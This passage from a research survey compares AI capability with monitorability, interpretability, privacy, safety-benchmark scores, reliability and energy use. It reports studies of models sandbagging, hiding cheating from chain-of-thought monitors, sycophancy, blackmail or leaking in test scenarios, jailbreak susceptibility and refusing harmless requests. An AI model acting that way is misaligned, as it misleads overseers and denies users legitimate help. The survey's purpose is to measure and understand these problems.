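where p₁ is how often the model shows the behaviour with the change and p₀ is how often it does so without. The researchers estimated each rate from 30 attempts and kept the problems with a positive estimate. If the change does nothing, however, chance alone makes about half of the estimates positive, and a monitor cannot find evidence of an effect that never occurred.

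In a test of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, monitorability seemed to fall late in reinforcement learning. Guan and colleagues looked at the answers and found that many of the mistakes counted as sandbagging were probably ordinary errors. They now use 18 of each set of 30 attempts to select problems with a clear effect and the other 12 to compute the score. From about step 600 of training, too few problems pass this selection for them to report a score.

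### A smaller model with a longer chain of thought

OpenAI had a reason to expect larger models to be harder to monitor, because a larger model does more computation per token and so can do more of its reasoning inside the network, where a monitor that reads text cannot detect it. But a smaller model may make poorer use of its chain of thought, which could give the monitor less information.

To see which effect was stronger, the researchers pretrained a family of models, the largest using about 100 times as much computation as the smallest. They then trained every model by reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks and tested each at many levels of reasoning effort. They measured capability as the average score on GPQA Diamond (a graduate-level science test), AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) and Codeforces (competitive programming).

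Comparing a large model directly with a small one would mix the effects of size and capability. The researchers therefore compared models at effort levels that gave them equal capability, using linear interpolation to estimate scores between the levels they had tested. They found that a smaller model at higher effort could usually match the capability of a larger one at low effort while being easier to monitor.

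To illustrate what a developer gives up for this, suppose the large model has ten times as many weights as the small one, and computation is proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens.

| Option | Relative size | Tokens per answer | Computation | Capability | Monitorability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, low effort | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 60% | 0.50 |
| Large model, medium effort | 10 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 63% | 0.55 |
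| Small model, high effort | 1 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 60% | 0.75 |

A developer who runs the large model at low effort can switch to the small one at high effort. Capability stays at 60 per cent and monitorability rises from 0.50 to 0.75, but each answer takes twice as much computation. Spending that extra computation on the large model instead would raise its capability to 63 per cent. Compared with that option, the small model scores three points lower on capability and 0.20 higher on monitorability.

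The extra computation and the lost capability are both forms of the monitorability tax. OpenAI describes the capability loss as small. Switching to a smaller model works only at capability levels it can reach, so a developer who needs the largest model's best scores may not have that option.

OpenAI trained each model only once, so it could not measure how much monitorability varies between identical training runs. That matters because the family's "medium" model fell well off the trend. The capability tests also resembled the training tasks, and a smaller model that matches a larger one in mathematics might do worse on unfamiliar work. The comparison did not count elapsed time either. In the invented example, even if the small model writes each token five times as fast, its 20,000 tokens take four times as long as the large model's 1,000.

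The same study followed two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs. Monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little. OpenAI cautions that it has data from only two runs and that much larger runs might still reduce monitorability.

Developers may be able to get a better trade-off than the family of models showed. When the researchers asked a model follow-up questions about its answer and let the monitor read the new chain of thought, monitorability improved, especially at low effort. Developers can limit the extra computation by asking these questions only about answers that look suspicious. Larger monitors with more reasoning effort also did better. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that post-training designed to keep information about the output in the chain of thought improved the prediction of safety-related behaviour on three benchmarks.

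The result also depends on how OpenAI measured monitorability. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a language model to rate whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contains everything needed to reach the answer. Several leading models scored highly on both. A chain of thought could score highly on both ratings and still omit why the model chose to cheat, so the two methods might rank the same family of models differently.

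OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, its current flagship, is less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) says that Astra also uses a different architecture, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

### Interpretability and sparse networks

A monitor reads what a model writes, but researchers can also try to understand a model by tracing the calculations inside it. This is difficult because each unit in an ordinary network connects to many others and may help represent many unrelated concepts. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to prevent this by training small language models on Python code and forcing most of the weights to zero, which removes the corresponding connections. After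 each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

They measured capability by pretraining loss, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. To measure interpretability, they wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing a program, such as closing a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. They then worked out how much of the network each task required:

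1. An algorithm switches off parts of the network by freezing each one at its average level of activity.
2. It searches for the smallest set of parts that still does the task to a fixed standard. The standard is a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right continuation a probability of about 86 per cent.
3. The researchers count the nonzero weights that connect the remaining parts. These parts and connections are the circuit for that task.
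4. They take the geometric mean of the 20 counts. The geometric mean of 10 and 1,000 is 100, so one very large circuit affects the result less than it would affect an ordinary average.

A sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model with the same pretraining loss. Keeping only the circuit for a task preserved performance on that task, and removing only that circuit severely damaged performance.

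The researchers varied both the number of nonzero weights and the total size of the network. When they reduced the nonzero weights at a fixed total size, the model moved along the frontier, with smaller circuits but worse text prediction. When they made the network wider, the whole frontier moved outward, and capability and interpretability both improved if the number of nonzero weights stayed the same.

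Doubling the width of every layer about quadruples the number of possible connections but only doubles the number of units. If the number of nonzero weights stays the same, each unit has half as many connections on average, which makes it easier to trace. The training procedure also has about four times as many places to put those weights, so it can choose more useful ones.

Small circuits are useful only if people can understand them, so the researchers spent about a day studying each of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple. The circuit for closing quotation marks has nine connections. One unit detects that a quotation mark has occurred, and another records whether it was single or double. At the end of the text, the model looks up the earlier mark and copies its type.

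A second circuit determines whether a list is closed with one bracket or two. Because it averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far, the researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes, and tests confirmed this. Ordinary models of similar capability made the same kind of mistake. Correctly predicting behavior on new inputs is better evidence of understanding a circuit than finding that it has few connections.

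The chart of capability against interpretability leaves out computation, which is the method's main drawback. Sparse models take between 100 and 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar capability. Some of this is due to software and training methods that could improve, but Gao and colleagues also cite fundamental constraints and think sparse models are unlikely ever to be as efficient as ordinary ones. A developer who widens the network to improve both capability and interpretability therefore needs even more computation.

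Some circuits are more complicated. The components of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers left out further components with another 1,217. They acknowledge that freezing a part at its average activity is an imperfect test of what it does. The title of a 2026 post, *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, suggests that the circuits may not match how the models work. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), a follow-up on individual weights, cites the post.

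Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with extra components that translate between the two. In two examples, they changed a unit in the sparse model and translated the change to the ordinary model, whose prediction moved in the expected direction. If this works on larger models, developers could keep an efficient model and use the sparse one only to study it. The evidence so far comes from small four-layer models and tasks such as choosing a quotation mark.

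### What differential privacy guarantees

Language models can memorize parts of their training text and repeat them to users, which is a problem if the text contains private information. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one piece of training data can affect the finished model. A training procedure A satisfies it if

Pr[A(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ O] + δ

for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one piece of data, and for any set O of possible results. The number ε is the privacy budget. At ε = 0 and δ = 0, the results would be equally likely with or without the piece of data, so nobody could learn anything about it from the model. Larger values allow more influence. The number δ permits a tiny extra probability beyond the limit.

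Google released VaultGemma, a model with a billion weights, in September 2025. *VaultGemma* (2025), the company's technical report, gives a differential privacy guarantee with an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Including a particular sequence in the training data can therefore make any result at most about 7.4 (e²) times as likely. If the model would have a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing something without training on the sequence, training on it could raise that chance to at most about 0.74 per cent.

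Ordinary training adjusts the weights using the average gradient over a batch of examples. Private training first shortens any example's gradient that exceeds a fixed length, to limit that example's influence, and then adds random noise to the average. The noise hides each example's contribution but makes learning less accurate.

Larger batches help because they dilute the noise. VaultGemma's batches contained about 518,000 sequences on average. The same total noise in a batch of 1,000 would have been about 500 times larger relative to the average gradient. But larger batches use more computation, so the developer trades computation for accuracy at a given level of privacy.

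### The exchange between privacy, computation and accuracy

In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured the trade-off between privacy and loss in models with 4.5 million to 778 million weights. They trained the models with no noise and with 18 levels of noise, and recorded the loss throughout training. From these measurements they built a function that predicts the loss from a model's size, the number of training steps, and the ratio of noise to batch size. Privacy affects the prediction only through the noise, and a separate calculation gives the amount needed for a chosen ε, dataset and batch size.

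The computation needed for training is approximately

C = 6 × M × B × S × T

where M is the number of weights, B the number of sequences in a batch, S the number of tokens in a sequence and T the number of steps. With a fixed C and S, doubling the batch means halving either the model or the number of steps. McKenna and colleagues found that the best private model is usually at least ten times smaller than the best non-private model for the same computation, because private training gains so much from large batches. Choosing the settings well saved between 5 and 100 times the computation of their baseline settings, with similar privacy and accuracy.

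Once the batch is large enough, however, more computation may not reduce the loss further unless the developer also adds data or weakens the privacy guarantee. Sinha and McKenna (2025), in *VaultGemma*, a post announcing the model, similarly report that relaxing the guarantee brings diminishing returns unless computation or data also increases. The accuracy a developer gains by relaxing privacy therefore depends on how much computation and data it has.

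Google used an extended version of these scaling laws to plan VaultGemma, and the predicted loss was within 1 per cent of the actual one. The model's scores on common tests show what the guarantee cost in capability:

| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion weights | Gemma 3, 1 billion weights, no privacy guarantee | GPT-2, 1.5 billion weights, no privacy guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
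| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google says that privately trained models now perform about as well as non-private models from about five years earlier. VaultGemma, its privately trained model, beat GPT-2 at trivia but scored almost nine points lower at choosing the right ending for a passage. VaultGemma also used the older Gemma 2 training data and design, so comparing it with Gemma 3 does not isolate the effect of private training.

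### Costs that the loss does not show

The scaling laws predict loss, which is an average over all kinds of text. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) tested factual accuracy instead. They asked models to write Wikipedia articles and used another model to check each claim against the real article. On science topics, 39.5 per cent of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.3 per cent for a Gemma 2 model that had the same mix of training data but about twice as many weights. A GPT-2 model scored 39.1 per cent, although its training data predated all of the articles.

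They also fine-tuned a non-private model, GPT-J, on new articles under different privacy budgets. On articles about AI, 37.7 per cent of claims were correct without privacy, 33.8 per cent at ε = 16 and 31.6 per cent at ε = 8. The model scored 32.9 per cent before fine-tuning, so at the strictest setting it had apparently learned nothing useful about these topics. On science articles, tightening ε from 16 to 8 made almost no difference. The privately trained models often predicted the text of an article better than the non-private one, but the articles they generated contained more false claims. Measuring the trade-off by loss can therefore understate the drop in factual accuracy.

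This loss is partly due to the guarantee itself, since a private model should behave almost as if it had never seen a fact that appears in only one training sequence. A theorem by Kalai and Vempala implies that a calibrated model also tends to invent facts of this rare kind. Ramesh and colleagues tested how much repetition helps by teaching fictional facts to GPT-2. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once in each pass through the data. With a privacy budget of ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, and at ε = 13 or below the model learned none. VaultGemma has a stricter budget than any of these and still answers some trivia questions, so these thresholds do not apply to training with far larger batches and more data.

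Repetition also weakens the protection, because the guarantee treats two copies of a sequence as separate pieces of data. By a standard property of differential privacy, five copies raise the limit from e² (about 7.4) to e¹⁰ (about 22,000), which is practically no protection. When Google prompted VaultGemma with 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples, though, the model never continued with the next 50 tokens, exactly or nearly.

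*Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, by Diwan, Wang and Alabi, reports a similar test on text that appears at least five times in a large public collection. VaultGemma completed 7.6 per cent of the passages exactly, compared with 10.9 per cent for a Gemma 2 model with about two billion weights. This is consistent with Google's result and with the guarantee, which was not meant to cover repeated text. But if a developer's data contain many copies of the same private document, private training may sacrifice capability for much less privacy than ε suggests.

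### Which trade-offs narrowed with scale

Only the sparse models clearly improved on both properties as they grew, and they needed a very large amount of computation to do so. Larger models were harder to monitor than smaller ones of equal capability, but lengthening a model's chain of thought tended to make it both more capable and easier to monitor. A developer who adds computation this way may therefore face no conflict between capability and monitorability, though the model will be more expensive and slower to run. In private training, extra computation narrows the gap in accuracy as long as there is enough data to go with it, and past that point the trade-off remains.

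These experiments don't show what would happen in the best current models. Gao and colleagues have not managed to scale sparse models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable, and complex behaviour might need circuits too large for anyone to read. When Google released VaultGemma, it had a billion weights and was the largest openly available model trained privately from the start. A curve fitted to small models is most convincing when it correctly predicts a larger model's results in advance, as the privacy scaling law did for VaultGemma's loss. Neither the monitorability study nor the sparsity study tested its curve this way.

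## Comparisons of released models

Outside researchers can rarely retrain a commercial model with and without a change, but they can test the finished product. They usually give many released models the same tests of several properties and look for patterns in the scores. This lets them study models far larger than those in most controlled experiments. But the patterns are mainly evidence about whether two properties changed together, not about what caused the change.

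Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) set the pattern for these comparisons with *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM). They tested 30 models from 12 organisations on 16 core tasks, including question answering and summarisation. They aimed to measure accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency on every task, and covered 98 of the 112 combinations of task and property. Before HELM, the average model had results on only 18 per cent of the core tasks, and some prominent models had no test in common. Researchers had also tended to measure properties such as toxicity on separate sets of questions. If a model summarises news accurately in one test and writes toxic replies to provocative prompts in another, the results don't show whether being accurate conflicts with avoiding toxicity in either use.

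HELM has since grown to 142 models and 51 benchmarks, according to Desai and colleagues. The Open LLM Leaderboard covers 4,576 models but only six benchmarks.

A comparison can be unfair even when every model gets the same questions, because the format of the questions can change the ranking. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose a sensible ending to a passage. In HELM, the model OPT scored 79 per cent on this test when it considered each ending separately, but 30 per cent, not much better than guessing, when it saw all the endings together. The better format also varied between models.

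### How pooling can hide or invent a trade-off

Suppose two developers with small budgets and two with large ones each release a model.

| Model | Budget | Capability | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | Low | 40 | 60 |
| X | Low | 50 | 50 |
| Y | High | 70 | 80 |
| Z | High | 80 | 70 |

The correlation coefficient, r, runs from −1, when one property falls in a straight line as the other rises, to +1, when they rise together. For these four models,

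r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²] = 500 / √(1,000 × 500) ≈ 0.71

where x is capability, y is safety, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. Someone who saw only this figure might conclude that there was no conflict between capability and safety. But at each budget, ten more points of capability come with ten fewer points of safety. The larger budget raised average capability from 45 to 75 and average safety from 55 to 75, which hides the conflict.

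A buyer who can afford any of the models can ignore W and X, because Y and Z each dominate both. A developer with a fixed budget still has to choose between capability and safety.

Comparisons of released models can also show a trade-off that doesn't exist. Suppose a company builds four prototypes that score (50, 50), (50, 80), (80, 50) and (80, 80) on capability and safety. The correlation between the two scores is zero. If the company releases all but the prototype that is poor at both, the correlation among the released models is −0.5.

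HELM illustrates the pooling problem. It found no strong trade-off between accuracy and efficiency across all 30 models. Within each family, such as the different sizes of GPT-3, larger models were consistently more accurate but required more resources to train and run. Differences between families obscured this pattern in the pooled results. For example, an Anthropic model with 52 billion parameters was among the three most accurate, alongside a model from Microsoft and NVIDIA that was ten times its size.

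### Which safety scores rise with capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, carried out the first large study of whether more capable models do better on safety tests. The title is their word for presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. They worked in three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and rescaled each benchmark so that the models had an average of 0 and a variance of 1.
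2. They combined these into one capability score for each model, w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂, where each z is a rescaled score and each w a weight. The squares of the weights add up to 1, and the weights are the ones that spread the models out as much as possible. This single number captured 71 per cent of the variation in the scores.
3. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. It is +1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

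In these results, a positive number means that more capable models did better on the safety test:

| Safety benchmark | What a good score requires | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising right and wrong in everyday situations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Writing replies that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
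| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests in disguise | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventures | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's own opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. Ren and colleagues argue that a developer could raise its scores on these benchmarks just by training a larger model, and so should not present the improvement as progress in safety. A property that correlates closely with capability can still be important. If TruthfulQA measures something worth having, more capable models have more of it, and safety researchers may do more good by working on something else.

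Safety scores correlated with training computation almost as strongly as with capability. The correlation with computation was 0.82 for ETHICS and 0.83 for TruthfulQA. This resembles the invented example, in which a larger budget raised both scores. The study therefore cannot show whether capability and truthfulness conflict among models trained with the same amount of computation.

Ren and colleagues describe several of the negative correlations as low because they mainly asked whether a safety benchmark merely measures capability. The negative sign matters for identifying trade-offs, because it means that more capable models scored worse. More capable models were markedly more sycophantic. They also did somewhat worse against jailbreaks, but with only 26 models, unrelated properties could easily show a correlation of 0.3 in either direction by chance.

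The WMDP result is the strongest and the least surprising. The benchmark consists of questions about biology, chemistry and computer security whose answers could help someone build weapons, and the researchers reversed the scores so that wrong answers counted as safe. A model with more knowledge of biology will nearly always look more dangerous, whether or not it would share that knowledge.

Robustness tests sometimes correlated with capability in opposite directions. AdvGLUE adds typos and paraphrases to ordinary language questions. Scores on it had a correlation of 0.66 with capability, close to the 0.62 for the unaltered questions, so the alterations hardly changed what the test measured. Resistance to all three kinds of jailbreak in the study correlated negatively with capability. Image classifiers with higher accuracy on ImageNet tended to do better on naturally confusing photographs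 (a correlation of 0.98) but worse under a pixel attack (−0.42).

How closely calibration tracked accuracy depended on how calibration was measured. Across chat models, accuracy had a correlation of 0.96 with the Brier score, a common measure, but only 0.20 with a measure of calibration error alone. The Brier score averages the squared difference between a model's stated probabilities and the actual outcomes, so it also reflects accuracy. Suppose model F is right 60 per cent of the time and always states 60 per cent confidence, while model G is right 90 per cent of the time and always states 99 per cent. F is perfectly calibrated and G is overconfident. In a simple version of the score that counts only confidence in the chosen answer, F scores 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. G scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the uncertainty in its results plus (0.99 − 0.9)² ≈ 0.01 for its overconfidence, or about 0.10. Lower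 is better, so G gets the better score because it is more accurate.

### Results on newer models

Desai and colleagues partly replicated these findings. About half of their 53 models came out after October 2024, and their results held for both the older and newer ones. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were still more closely related to capability benchmarks than to one another.

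Accuracy on the bias test BBQ could be cited as evidence that capability reduces bias, and the test's separate bias score as evidence that capability increases it. One question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The passage does not say, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may fail because it is biased or because it reasons poorly, which helps explain why accuracy on BBQ rises with reasoning ability. The bias score records the direction of a model's errors. In HELM, the three models with the highest accuracy on BBQ were the only ones whose answers to ambiguous questions leaned towards common social prejudices.

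Desai and colleagues also found a clear conflict between two safety properties. Models that refused more harmful requests tended to refuse more harmless ones too. This matches the experiments in which safety training reduced harmful answers but increased needless refusals. A model that told the two kinds of request apart could do well on both tests, so the correlation is not evidence that the conflict is unavoidable. It suggests that released models differ more in how readily they refuse than in how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

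Part of any such pattern may come from how researchers score the tests. Desai and colleagues compared benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal that used different scoring methods. Two benchmarks ranked models more similarly if another language model graded the answers to both, and this mattered more than whether they were meant to measure the same thing. A correlation between a capability test and a safety test could therefore arise because the same kind of grader favors the same models.

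### A trade-off that disappeared

Much recent work concerns agents, which can do harm by acting as well as by writing. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. One benchmark, R-Judge, tests whether a model can judge from records of an agent's behaviour if the agent acted safely. Another, AgentHarm, gives the model harmful tasks and rates it as safer the less of them it completes.

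A convincing trade-off or synergy can appear by chance when only a handful of models are compared. After the researchers had tested seven models, those that were better at recognising harmless records on R-Judge were less safe on AgentHarm, with a rank correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When the researchers drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

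Another weakness of AgentHarm for this purpose is that it gives the same credit to a model that refuses a harmful task as to one that tries and fails. Llama-3.1-8B had the safest score of the 18 models, 0.89, but the second-lowest score on graduate-level science, so some of its apparent safety may be incompetence. If so, making the model more capable would make it look less safe even if it attempted harmful tasks just as often.

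R-Judge's main score can mislead too. It combines recall, the share of unsafe records that a model flags, with precision, the share of flagged records that really are unsafe. A model that calls everything unsafe has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, because 52.7 per cent of the records are unsafe. Its score is

2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.69

Five of the 21 real models that gave enough usable answers scored lower than this, although all five could tell safe and unsafe records apart to some degree.

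Wang and colleagues then compared general knowledge with three other kinds of behaviour. More knowledgeable models succeeded more often at ordinary customer-service tasks, with a correlation of 0.60. They behaved worse in fictional scenarios that gave them a reason to blackmail someone or leak information, with a correlation of −0.44 across 21 models. Adding newer models and models from more developers weakened this correlation to −0.16 across 40 models, though that is too few to rule out a relationship as strong as the first estimate. With the added models, the correlation between knowledge and resistance to jailbreaks rose from 0.08 to 0.34.

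Comparing models from the same developer reduces the pooling problem. Among the six companies with at least four models each, the correlations between knowledge and safety differed in sign and averaged −0.14 for the blackmail and leaking scenarios and 0.26 for jailbreaks. Models with similar knowledge but different developers often differed in safety, although chance could explain some of these differences with so few models per company. The differences are evidence against the impossibility reading, at least at these levels of knowledge, because some models are safer than others that are just as knowledgeable.

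*PropensityBench* (2025) measures how inclined models are towards dangerous behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity. It found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and popularity on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, and concluded that general capability is "largely decoupled" from safety. A weak correlation across all models cannot establish that, because accuracy and efficiency in HELM also looked nearly unrelated until the researchers looked at each model family separately.

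### Whether reliability keeps pace

Average accuracy does not guarantee that a system is reliable. In HELM, more accurate models were generally more robust, but there were sharp exceptions. The 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and NVIDIA was the third most accurate on questions about stories, with 72.6 per cent, but its score fell to 38.9 per cent after small changes to the text, such as typos.

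*Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert et al., *Nature*, 2024) compared models in the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families as developers enlarged them and trained them to follow instructions. The tasks included addition, anagrams and science questions. Later models got more answers right, but on hard questions they were more likely to give a plausible wrong answer where earlier models had often avoided the question or given an irrelevant reply. People checking the answers often missed these errors. The researchers found no difficulty level at which users could trust the models completely.

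The title is broader than the findings, since the later models were more accurate and less sensitive to how people phrased a question. They were less reliable in that users had fewer warnings of a mistake. All these models are now old, so the study is best read as a description of what developers got from larger models and instruction training up to about 2023.

One issue for agents is whether they succeed every time. Suppose one agent always completes the same 80 of 100 tasks, and another has an 80 per cent chance of success on each attempt at any task. Both have an accuracy of 80 per cent. If each agent attempts every task five times, the first completes 80 tasks on all five attempts, while the second does so on about 33 (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The first agent is more useful because its owner can learn which tasks to give it.

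In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of consistency along with robustness, predictability and safety. They tested 14 models on two agent benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. Reliability did not fall, so this is a lag rather than a trade-off. The result fits the diversion reading if developers had concentrated on average accuracy, but test scores alone cannot show whether more attention to consistency would have improved it.

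### Invented facts and the scoring of wrong answers

In 2025 OpenAI reported that its newer reasoning models invented more facts about people than an older one. The figures, from the system card for o3 and o4-mini, come from a set of questions called PersonQA. OpenAI later compared o4-mini with another small reasoning model on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, in a post that accompanied *Why Language Models Hallucinate* by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues. The last two columns here follow from the published figures, on the assumption that the PersonQA rates are shares of all questions:

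| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 31 |
| PersonQA | o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 26 |
| PersonQA | o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | −12 |
| SimpleQA | GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |

On PersonQA, o3 gave twice as many wrong answers as the older o1, but it also gave more right ones. OpenAI attributed this to o3 making more claims overall. The share of questions answered was 29 percentage points higher for o3 than for o1, with right answers up 12 points and wrong answers up 17, as one would expect if o3 guessed at questions that o1 left unanswered. If so, o3 may know as much as o1 or more, and differ mainly in how readily it answers. The smaller o4-mini did worse than both, with fewer right answers and more wrong ones.

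The SimpleQA figures bring out the effect of scoring. By accuracy alone, o4-mini wins by two points. But it was wrong on 75 per cent of the questions, and GPT-5-thinking-mini was wrong on 26 per cent because it declined to answer about half of them. Suppose each wrong answer loses k points, so that

score = right − k × wrong

GPT-5-thinking-mini scores higher whenever 49k is greater than 2, or k is greater than about 0.04. The ranking therefore reverses even if a wrong answer does only a twentieth as much harm as a right answer does good. At k = 1, GPT-5-thinking-mini leads by 47 points, but a model that never answered these questions would score zero, which is higher than either model's score.

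The comparison between o1 and o3 is closer. o3 scores higher when k, the penalty for a wrong answer, is below 12/17 (about 0.7), and o1 scores higher above that. Whether o3 was an improvement on this test therefore depends on how harmful a wrong answer is to the person asking.

Some benchmarks now penalise errors. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), from the testing company Artificial Analysis, adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for abstaining, so developers have a reason to teach a model when to abstain. Scores range from −100 to 100. When the benchmark came out in November 2025, the best model scored 4.8 and only three scored above zero, so for nearly all the models wrong answers were at least as common as right ones. The questions are deliberately hard, and developers have since replaced those models.

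### Energy and accuracy

Energy use is easier to define than safety. *Tug of Watts* measured it for 13 open models, with 270 million to 14 billion weights, as they answered medical questions. Each model was tested as released and again after fine-tuning on the same kind of questions, for a total of 26 variants. All of them ran on a single NVIDIA A40, a graphics processor for servers. Software read the processor's power use directly but estimated that of the rest of the computer.

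Nine of the 26 variants were on the frontier. These are five of them, with the energy that each used to complete the tests:

| Variant | Accuracy | Energy | Energy per extra point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, as released | 60.9% | 22 watt-hours | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, as released | 69.6% | 38 watt-hours | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 74.2% | 54 watt-hours | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 76.9% | 64 watt-hours | 3.7 |
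| Qwen3-14B, fine-tuned | 81.0% | 89 watt-hours | 6.0 |

The last column gives the extra watt-hours for each point of accuracy gained over the row above. In the last step, each point takes more than three times as much energy as in the first. These values are approximate because the accuracy figures have margins of error of about three points. The energy figures exclude fine-tuning.

The other 17 variants involved avoidable losses in accuracy or energy use, and model size did not reliably predict which variants these were. As released, Qwen3-8B used more energy than Qwen3-4B and was slightly less accurate. Llama-3.1-8B, which is twice the size of Qwen3-4B, used slightly less energy and was about a point more accurate. None of the Gemma models reached the frontier, with or without fine-tuning.

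*Tug of Watts* describes the benefits of larger models as marginal. Within the fine-tuned Qwen3 family, accuracy rose by 64 per cent from the smallest model to the largest, while energy use rose by 187 per cent. These percentages are not directly comparable, because accuracy is capped at 100 per cent and energy use is not. Between the same two models, the share of wrong answers fell from about 50 to 19 per cent, and a clinic might well consider that reduction worth the additional 58 watt-hours.

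In *A Measurement Study of LLM Inference Trade-offs Across Edge Continuum Hardware*, Khatib, Symeonides and colleagues (2026) also found that size was an unreliable guide. They tested small open models on general knowledge questions, using a compact Jetson computer and a server. Compressed versions of Phi 2 and the 3-billion-weight Llama 3.2 took up similar space, but the Llama versions were more accurate and faster.

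### Agents, energy and delay

Having several copies of a model work together can also use more energy. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* compared four arrangements: a plain query to a model, a single agent, two agents that check each other's work, and a team of four with different roles. The researchers ran six open models with 4 to 20 billion weights on five software tasks, such as writing code and finding security flaws. They did 1,840 runs in total, on a workstation and two servers.

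Teams of four used 6.4 times as much energy as plain queries on average and took 6.1 times as long. But plain queries had the highest average accuracy on four of the five tasks, and teams did best only on the fifth, finding security flaws. Of the 66 configurations on the frontiers for accuracy, energy and delay, 36 were plain queries, 23 were single agents, six were pairs and one was a team.

In most of these tests, using a team of agents took more energy and time without improving the results. This may not hold for larger models or longer projects. The tasks were short, and writing a single function leaves little work for four agents to divide. The teams also followed designs from earlier research that had not been tuned for these models. The wording of the prompt sometimes mattered far more than the number of agents. On one task, extracting structured information from computer logs, accuracy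 ranged from 3.4 to 54.3 per cent depending on the prompt.

Energy and delay were almost interchangeable, with a correlation of 0.987 between their logarithms. This is to be expected, because

energy = average power × time

and if a machine draws roughly constant power while working, a job that takes twice as long uses twice as much energy. Anyone who shortens a job on a given machine will usually save energy as well, and so avoid a trade-off between the two.

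The trade-off can return when choosing between machines, because a faster machine may draw much more power. In the tests by Khatib and colleagues, the server's graphics processor produced text faster than the Jetson, but the Jetson used less energy. The measurements covered the Jetson's entire power draw but only the server's main processors, so the server's true figure was higher and the Jetson's advantage was probably larger than it appeared. The server without its graphics processor was slower than either and used more energy.

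Network delay may also keep the fastest machine from giving users the fastest answers. When Khatib and colleagues recalculated the results with an assumed delay of 30 or 60 milliseconds for each token the server sent, the server's lead shrank. The Jetson became more competitive for users who need quick replies, but the server remained the better choice for the more accurate models.

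## Methods for weighing several properties together

Testing several properties gives a buyer several numbers for each system but no overall ranking. People use four main methods to choose a system from these numbers, and the methods can lead to different choices. Suppose a clinic has tested three new systems on its own questions and measured their energy use in watt-hours per 100 answers.

| System | Accuracy | Energy |
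|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 10 |
| Y | 70% | 2 |
| Z | 78% | 5.5 |

The methods ask the clinic for different information:

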